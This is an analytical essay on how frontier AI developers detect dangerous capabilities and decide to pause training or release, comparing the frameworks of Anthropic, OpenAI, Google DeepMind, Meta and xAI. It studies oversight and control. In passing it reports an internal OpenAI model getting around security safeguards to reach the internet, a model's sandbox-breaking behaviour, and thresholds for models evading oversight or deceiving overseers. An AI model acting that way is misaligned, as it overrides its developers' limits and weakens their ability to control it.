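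Google DeepMind says that if progress makes the buffer inadequate, it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds, either of which could restore the buffer. But it may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Such an update is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but the company could also easily use it to avoid acting on an inconvenient alert. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the new version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

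The company's experience with biological and other weapons risks shows why it is hard to tell the difference. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than its predecessors on LAB-Bench. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in between, and says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, since multiple-choice questions are a weak guide to whether someone can make a weapon. Scoring Gemini 3 Pro against the old alert threshold as well would have shown how much of the change came from the revision rather than the model.

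In cybersecurity, several Google DeepMind models have reached the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary of the model's documentation. Google DeepMind judged that none of them had reached the critical level. It responded with safeguards and continued to release models. In October 2026, eleven months after its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said in a passage quoted by thezvi that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level.

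If the relevant skill had doubled every 122 days, it would have grown more than sixfold in those eleven months. The alert threshold must therefore have been far below the critical level, unless the skill grew more slowly or the company changed its interpretation of the critical level. The company had plenty of notice, but it couldn't determine from the alert when to stop.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also relied on a buffer, setting the trigger level on its tests below the level of danger that would require stronger safeguards. Because of the fourfold testing rule, this buffer had to be wider than fourfold, just as Google DeepMind's had to be wider than sixfold. Anthropic's response was stricter because the policy required it to pause before analysing the result. The Risk Reports it adopted in February 2026 do not commit it to a margin that anyone could check against its testing schedule.

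### Would wide margins cause needless pauses?

The main objection to a low warning level is that it would stop many models that were never going to be dangerous. A developer that paused at 32 per cent of the threshold might hold up a useful product for months because of a risk two model generations away. If Google DeepMind had stopped work every time a model reached its cyber alert threshold, it would have paused for at least four models that it judged to be below the critical level. Staff may also stop taking warnings seriously after repeated false alarms.

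One reply is that a needless pause does much less harm than a late one. If crossing the threshold unprepared would do 100 times as much damage as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing is above 1 per cent. This is persuasive for society as a whole but less so for a company, which pays for the pause while the public would suffer most of the damage from a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore choose a narrower margin than the public would want.

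A better reply is that the first warning could trigger more frequent testing instead of a pause. A developer could test every 90 days until a model reaches 54 per cent of the threshold, then switch to a one-day test every week. With three days for the decision and one for the action, the total delay would fall to 12 days, so the developer could wait until 93 per cent before pausing. If it wanted a 14-day expert test to confirm the result first, the figure would be 86 per cent. A model that stopped improving at 70 per cent would be tested more often but never paused. This plan works only if the weekly tests measure the right skill and growth doesn't suddenly accelerate.

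Google DeepMind's first framework allowed something similar. If a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready, the company could pause development or deployment, or it could introduce more precise tests. The second option is less disruptive, but it is safe only if the remaining margin is wide enough to cover the time those tests take.

An early warning can also give a developer time to build safeguards and avoid a pause. The Frontier Model Forum notes that addressing weapons and advanced cyber risks before deployment may take significant resources and lead time. If the safeguards take 90 days to build, the developer that tests every 30 days would have to start work at 48 per cent of the threshold to finish in time. It could keep training the model while its engineers worked, provided it was prepared to stop if they fell behind.

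## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed, and how long does it take?

Once staff have recognised a worrying result (t2), they have to report it to someone who can order a pause (t3). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe, in varying detail, who takes part in this decision stage, but they set almost no limits on how long it can last.

### From test result to decision

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. For each one, the company has chosen an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI doesn't say which team writes it. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it also examines a Safeguards Report and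 can again ask for more evidence before making a recommendation. OpenAI doesn't limit how many requests the group can make or how long each can take.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, has the final say and can decide without the advisory group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The chief executive could therefore order a pause the same day, but could also approve a launch without waiting for advice. The board can reverse the decision or order a different one. For risks that develop rapidly, OpenAI has a fast track in which the group treats the report as urgent and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. Even the fast track has no time limit.

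This process may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. In November OpenAI wrote that the conclusions of its stage-by-stage safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't guarantee that the group sees every worrying result.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and then prepares a response plan. A model at the critical level can go to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind doesn't say in its framework who that is. Elsewhere, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company.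 frontierrisk calls the framework's governance section "thin", which is fair because the section is one paragraph long and mentions "escalation procedures" without describing any.

Anthropic has changed its process more than the other two. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic had to "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. The company now sets out its judgement in Risk Reports. Since April 2026, it has had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly and get the Trust's approval when choosing outside reviewers.

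| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | Capabilities Report, author unnamed (no time limit) | Risk Report every three to six months; Capability Report under version 2.2 | Critical capability assessment, author unnamed (no time limit) |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group (no time limit) | Outside reviewers of Risk Reports | Internal and external experts "as needed" (no time limit) |
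| Decision | Chief executive or designee (no time limit) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under version 2.2 (no time limit) | Unnamed "governance function"; Launch Review forum for releases (no time limit) |
| Oversight | Board can reverse the decision | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review | AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet board members |
| Urgent cases | Fast track (no time limit) | "Promptly" under version 2.2 (no time limit) | Unspecified escalation procedures (no time limit) |

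The only deadline in the table is for publishing Risk Reports, so Anthropic could meet it every time and still spend ten weeks debating whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### Why the results are ambiguous

These arguments can take a long time because the companies describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would involve novices making weapons. OpenAI instead tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about each step, troubleshoot laboratory work and use tools to order materials. Evaluators then must judge whether a model that does well on these tasks would meaningfully help a novice in practice.

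A threshold's wording can also leave out dangerous capabilities. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and notes that it depends on "automating" attacks or the discovery of vulnerabilities. A model might make human hackers far more effective without automating anything from start to finish.

A company can find that a threshold it wrote has two meanings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that researchers were twice as productive or that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast. Researchers could become twice as productive without capabilities improving twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement in capabilities.

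Some thresholds are hard to confirm in time to act on them. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would go through about three generations of models before it could confirm the crossing. OpenAI's other test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, should give an earlier signal, but evaluators would have to agree on what counts as superhuman.

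All three companies fill these gaps with expert judgement. OpenAI refers to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

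### Two standards of proof

How quickly experts can decide depends on what they have to establish. The company responds either when it has shown that the model crossed the threshold or, under a more cautious standard, when it cannot rule that out.

Suppose an automated test raises an alarm, a 14-day expert test could confirm it, and the chief executive needs four days to decide. If the company requires proof that the threshold has been crossed, the order to pause comes after 18 days at the earliest. If it pauses whenever it can't rule out a crossing, the alarm may be enough, and the order can come after four days. The difference is larger if the expert test is inconclusive. A company that requires proof would then run another test while the model stayed in use, so it would benefit from slow testing. Under the other standard, the model would stay paused until evaluators could clear it, and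 the company would lose money while it waited.

Two decisions in 2025 relied on the cautious standard. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights and stop users getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold for these safeguards was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models.

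Part of Anthropic's evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a release), people using Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63 per cent, against 25 per cent for those without it. This large improvement gave Anthropic good reason to doubt that the model was still below the threshold, but it did not prove that the model had crossed it, because producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan. Anthropic also had plenty of notice, because it had said 87 days earlier, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

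OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer to complete tasks. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, and on 18 June it had said it expected upcoming models to reach High.

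Neither decision involved a pause. Both companies had safeguards ready and released their models with them, so they gave up relatively little by being cautious. Neither announced when staff had first seen a worrying result, so it is impossible to calculate how long the decisions took. The cautious standard is much harder to accept when the response is to halt a training run. OpenAI nevertheless used it for Astra, after a few days of evaluations, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

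One of Google DeepMind's thresholds uses the cautious standard. A model reaches the company's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

The main weakness of this cautious standard is that evaluators may eventually be unable to clear any new model. Anthropic's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this point is already close for the AI research threshold. The company found that the model had not crossed it, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Permanent safeguards on every frontier model might be sensible, but a permanent pause is a much bigger step. A company that adopts the standard therefore has to decide how likely a crossing must be, for example 1 per cent or 30 per cent, before it treats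 the threshold as crossed.

A company can also act on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November 2026. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

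A developer that acts on an accurate forecast could make the decision before the capability exists. Anthropic has good reason to try this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company has admitted that it did not always notice accelerating progress immediately and might miss it in future.

### What each day of waiting costs

How much doubt should be enough depends on the costs of pausing and of carrying on. A pause is worthwhile when

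p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the harm that a pause would avoid if it has, and C is the cost of the pause.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a pause costs $10 million a day, and a model that has crossed the threshold has a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm from such a model is $200 million a day. If evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, each further day of testing without a pause adds $40 million of expected harm, compared with the $10 million cost of pausing.

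| Probability that the model has crossed | Expected harm from 14 more days of testing without a pause | Cost of a 14-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $28 million | $140 million |
| 5% | $140 million | $140 million |
| 20% | $560 million | $140 million |
| 50% | $1,400 million | $140 million |

The developer should pause if the probability is above 5 per cent. This figure is the same for a two-day test and a two-month test because the expected harm and the losses from pausing both grow with each day. A wrong choice does more damage when the test is longer.

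Further testing is often a poor reason to delay a pause. A test that raised the probability from 20 to 60 per cent would not change the decision, because both figures are well above 5 per cent. A test that might lower it to 2 per cent would be useful, but the developer could run that test during the pause and resume work if the result was reassuring.

Waiting makes more sense when the initial probability of a crossing is low. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days late. It said the extra time had improved their quality and judged that the delay posed minimal risk. If the chance of a crossing was 1 per cent, those three days would have added $6 million of expected harm on the illustrative figures, much less than the $30 million cost of pausing.

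The biggest problem with the calculation is that nobody knows the daily chance of a disaster. If it is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the break-even probability rises from 5 to 50 per cent, so two people who agree about a test result can still disagree about whether to pause. The daily chance could be lower still for a model in a well-sealed sandbox, although further training might make that model more dangerous.

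### Should a company judge its own model?

A company that weighs only its own losses will demand more evidence before it pauses. If it expects to bear a tenth of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers, its break-even probability rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. If it expects to bear a twentieth, pausing is in its interest only once it is certain that the model has crossed the threshold.

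This can cause delay even if everyone at the company is honest, because a committee can request another test whenever the evidence is ambiguous, and it usually is. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. An adviser who repeatedly recommended expensive pauses might reasonably worry about reappointment.

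A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. More recently, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. These changes may have been improvements, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

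In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds are based on "vibes", although he thinks most of them are good. He disagrees with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Zvi concludes that Anthropic could not confidently say the factor was below 2. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so it doesn't prove him right, but he considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

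The companies' record has some good points. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided to take precautions in 2025 that they could have avoided by insisting on proof, and Anthropic's announcement to investors in November 2026 was unflattering to the company. But the 2025 decisions are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because neither company had to give up a launch.

Several proposals would involve outsiders in the decision. METR's template, for example, requires outside approval before developers scale up a leading model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might have.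 If a company assessed its own proof, it would still be judging itself, much as it does now.

The usual reply is that outsiders lack the access and speed to make these decisions. Altman and Brockman want to base the limits partly on perplexity, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company's private code produces them. OpenAI's framework offers outside capability testing only when the company thinks it is warranted and "when available and feasible". Reviewers also have a lot to read, since the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report runs to more than 60 pages.

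Companies can give outsiders access when they want to, so lack of access is a weak objection to letting outsiders judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR has also questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, so outsiders can evidently understand a company's evidence well enough to criticise it.

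The objection about speed is more serious if the model keeps running during the review. On the illustrative figures, a seven-day review of a model with a 20 per cent chance of having crossed adds $280 million of expected harm. The developer could avoid that harm by pausing when it hands over the results, at a cost of $70 million. Evaluators embedded in the company could shorten the review by seeing the results at the same time as its own safety staff. The cautious standard would also shorten it, since reviewers would only have to decide whether the company's evidence rules out a crossing, not prove that one occurred.

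Outside reviewers are also biased, but toward pausing, because a pause does them no harm. They might be blamed for a disaster they failed to prevent, but few people would notice if they delayed a safe model for a month. A rule that left the decision to outsiders would therefore also have to specify how likely it must be that a threshold was crossed before a pause is justified.

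## What do the companies' frameworks oblige them to stop?

Even a definite finding that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause only if the company's framework calls for one. The largest developers have all written conditions for stopping some activity, but the activities differ between companies, and nearly all the conditions give the company a way to continue.

### Five companies' pause clauses

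| Framework | What triggers a stop | What stops | What ends it | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic has a significant lead but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Development and deployment | A strong argument, or loss of the lead | "As needed"; no definition of a significant lead |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Further development | Safeguards that meet a standard OpenAI sets | Weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
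| Google DeepMind, versions 2 (February 2025) and 3.1 (2026) | A model reaches an alert threshold (version 2) or critical level (version 3.1) | Possibly development or deployment (version 2); external release (version 3.1) | Adequate safeguards, or acceptance of the remaining risk | "May involve" a hold |
| Meta (February 2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development | Safeguards that reduce the risk | "Uniquely" |
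| xAI (August 2025) | A model answers too many restricted questions, or keeping it running makes a catastrophe more likely | Release, or the running system | Fewer answers, or a "more targeted response" | "Materially and unjustifiably" |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) made the plainest promise. It committed Meta to stop developing any model that would be enough to carry out one of its listed catastrophic scenarios, and to secure that model only as far as was "commercially practicable". If a model gave significant help but wasn't enough by itself, Meta would keep developing it but not release it. However, the framework counts only what a model "uniquely" enables, so Meta could keep developing a model that can do only what a rival's model already does.

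xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical condition for release in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025): a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons. This measures how often a model refuses rather than what it can do, so xAI could satisfy it by training a very dangerous model to refuse more often. The company also provided for temporarily shutting down a system that was already running. Neither condition applies to a training run.

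Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest on training. Under version 2 of its framework, the response to an alert "may involve" pausing deployment or further development until adequate safeguards are available, so the company could continue without breaking its commitment. Version 3.1 has a firmer requirement that someone must accept the remaining risk of a model at the critical level, but this applies to external release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research, an area where much of the danger comes from the company's own use of the model.

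### What if a rival doesn't stop?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made their commitments depend partly on their competitors. In version 2 of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

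There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model with a 20 per cent chance of having crossed a threshold caused $40 million of expected harm a day, and pausing cost $10 million. If attackers could do 90 per cent of the same damage with a rival's model, the pause would prevent only $4 million of expected harm a day, which is less than it would cost.

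This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who already has one capable hacking model may gain little from a second, but the escape of a rival's model doesn't make a company's own model any safer. A general exception for competition is therefore too broad. Exceptions can also spread, because each company that weakens its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival is valuable because, if every developer adopted it, none could use the exception to justify weaker safeguards than its rivals have.

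### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the strictest of these commitments because it required the company to pause before it had finished analysing a worrying result. Its stated exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rival state acting recklessly, which is far more serious than ordinary commercial competition.

By 2025, a halt had become more of a last resort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But if the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if interim measures were inadequate. It would also pause pretraining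 any model at least as capable until the necessary security was in place.

Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the conduct of competitors part of its main rule on pausing. The old policy, as GovAI summarise it, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new commitment is in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can resume without that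 argument once it no longer has a significant lead. Version 3.4, published in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe.

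Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took significant responsibility for the change, which he had pushed for as an Anthropic employee. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was the company's fault.

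Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had originally promised. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, under which developers would delay deployment or development "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The reader thought it would be strange if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The objection is fair. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic never gave up the power to amend its policy, but amending a promise is different from using an exception within it, because the company has to make the change openly and outsiders can criticise it for doing so.

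A stronger defence of version 3.0 is that a strict promise can bias the company's judgement. If a crossed threshold means halting all training while rivals continue, staff have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A weaker promise that the company will keep may be more useful than a strict one that leads it to reinterpret its test results. But version 3.0 creates a similar incentive, since Anthropic can now avoid a delay by finding that its lead is not significant.

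### How long would a lead allow a company to pause?

Suppose a company is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival, and regards a lead of more than 30 days as significant. Its rival keeps working at the same pace. If the company pauses, it loses one day of its lead each day, so after 30 days it can resume. If its safeguards take 90 days to build, it will start again 60 days before they are ready. In general, the pause lasts for the shorter of

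- the time needed to contain the risk, and
- the company's lead minus the smallest lead it considers significant.

Under this clause, a company that is 20 days ahead or in second place wouldn't have to pause, however dangerous its models were.

Long leads seem to be rare. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, defending the size of his company's recent delay, said US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer also cannot know its lead exactly, because its rivals may have stronger models they have not released, so it could resume too early if it overestimated a rival's progress.

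Anthropic has been willing to give up part of its lead. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back a version of Mythos from February to June, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than any clause in its framework, but it concerns a delayed release. Stopping a training run would set the company back further, because it would also fall behind in developing its next model.

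### OpenAI's Critical level and the missing rewrite

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires them during development. This stricter rule makes sense because a Critical model could do harm even if OpenAI never released it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

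Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, also requires the company to "halt further development" once a model reaches Critical, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published this version. It had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had any.

Strictly interpreted, this clause requires OpenAI to stop development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. The company then has to apply those safeguards as development continues, but no outsider has to agree that they are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore end the halt quickly by setting a weak standard. The clause's major advantage over Anthropic's is that the halt doesn't end merely because a rival catches up.

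On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, the company declared Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December.

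The practices OpenAI announced alongside the rewrite suggest what it might contain. The company is adding stronger monitoring throughout development, introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier, and raising its requirements for scaling up post-training, the phase after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. These changes would help address capabilities that models gain between pretraining and release, which most older testing rules cover poorly. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation required.

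OpenAI has also described a stricter pause than the one in its framework. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, says researchers cannot continue their training runs until they meet the new requirements, however long that takes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company would also keep Astra work paused until staff had moved it to systems that met the new security standard.

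If the new framework includes this rule, researchers would have to show that a run meets the requirements before they could restart it. That would be considerably better than a process in which somebody has to argue for every pause. But OpenAI's leadership could still relax the requirements during a pause, so the rule would bind the researchers more than the company.

Companies can also stop for reasons other than the framework's capability thresholds. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company that relied only on thresholds might have kept training that model, because misbehaviour alone doesn't trigger the Critical clause.

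### Pauses that start without an alarm

Scheduling a pause in advance could help a developer avoid much of the delay in detecting a capability and deciding what to do. Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait that applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable until the wait ends.

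The wait targets recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones. AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says it may be able to in the near future. Even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen it over time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei describes such measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the principles he proposes for legislation.

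The invented 100-day training run shows why the length of the wait matters. A 14-day test of the finished model gives its result on day 114, just as the wait ends. If the decision takes four more days, the order comes on day 118, and researchers could already have spent four days using the model to improve its successor. With the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed as a minimum for the law, the order would come 42 days before the wait ended.

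A wait that expires on a fixed date also has a serious weakness, because if the test is late or inconclusive, work resumes automatically unless someone extends the wait. The company then has to argue again over whether to pause. A safer rule would make the wait last until evaluators had finished their tests and cleared the model. This would take longer and would again raise the problem of who should clear the model, but the developer would no longer benefit from slow testing.

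The wait is also limited in scope. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, points out that Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself what counts as capabilities research. The boundary is often unclear because, for example, a better method for making a model follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier, so a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait. And because the wait begins after training, it may not cover a checkpoint that staff use during training.

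Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the advantage of the newer one. This would be much less disruptive than stopping research for two weeks, but it would also slow progress less.

### How much time do these measures buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effects of the wait. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

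The second milestone is delayed more than the first because each generation of models starts contributing to research later, which in turn delays the next generation. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The estimates are useful for comparing measures but much less reliable for predicting dates.

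Lifland estimates that Anthropic's other voluntary pause, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the pause, so staff can improve their training methods and start the January run with a better plan than they had in November.

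Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because rival companies are close together. A company may lose much of its lead in that time, even if the delay hardly changes when the industry as a whole develops a dangerous model. The delay also gives staff more time for safety work. Reuters reports that Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing them before a more capable model exists could reduce the risk even if the model arrives only a few days later.

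### Who could undo Anthropic's pauses?

Anthropic could reverse both the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay. The wait is an experiment, and the company alone decides when the delay ends. Amodei hopes to "formalize" these steps over time. Until then, dropping them would probably be easier than changing the company's framework, since the 2023 policy required the board to approve changes.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm that the pretraining delay happened, because they never saw the original schedule. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The blog treats this as some evidence of the delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and believes that Anthropic did move something in its schedule.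 However, the prospectus doesn't oblige the company to keep waiting.

Outsiders could verify whether Anthropic keeps its commitment. In October, the company agreed to independent assessment by METR, whose embedded evaluators could check when training starts and whether researchers use a new model during the 14 days. Anthropic would have to give them access to its training schedules and usage logs, and let them publish any breach. The evaluators would not have the power to enforce the commitment.

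*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also postponed general releases so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The later pauses therefore did not prevent the company from selling new models before its listing, though the timing doesn't show that they are insincere.

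Amodei also made a much broader promise. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development, but wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would realise this. The promise would be more useful if Anthropic named the evidence that would convince it to stop, because without such a test staff and outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies. Anthropic could, for example, commit to stop if several independent teams found that none of its methods could reliably detect a model deceiving its overseers.

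### Altman and Brockman's limits

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed another kind of pause set in advance. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

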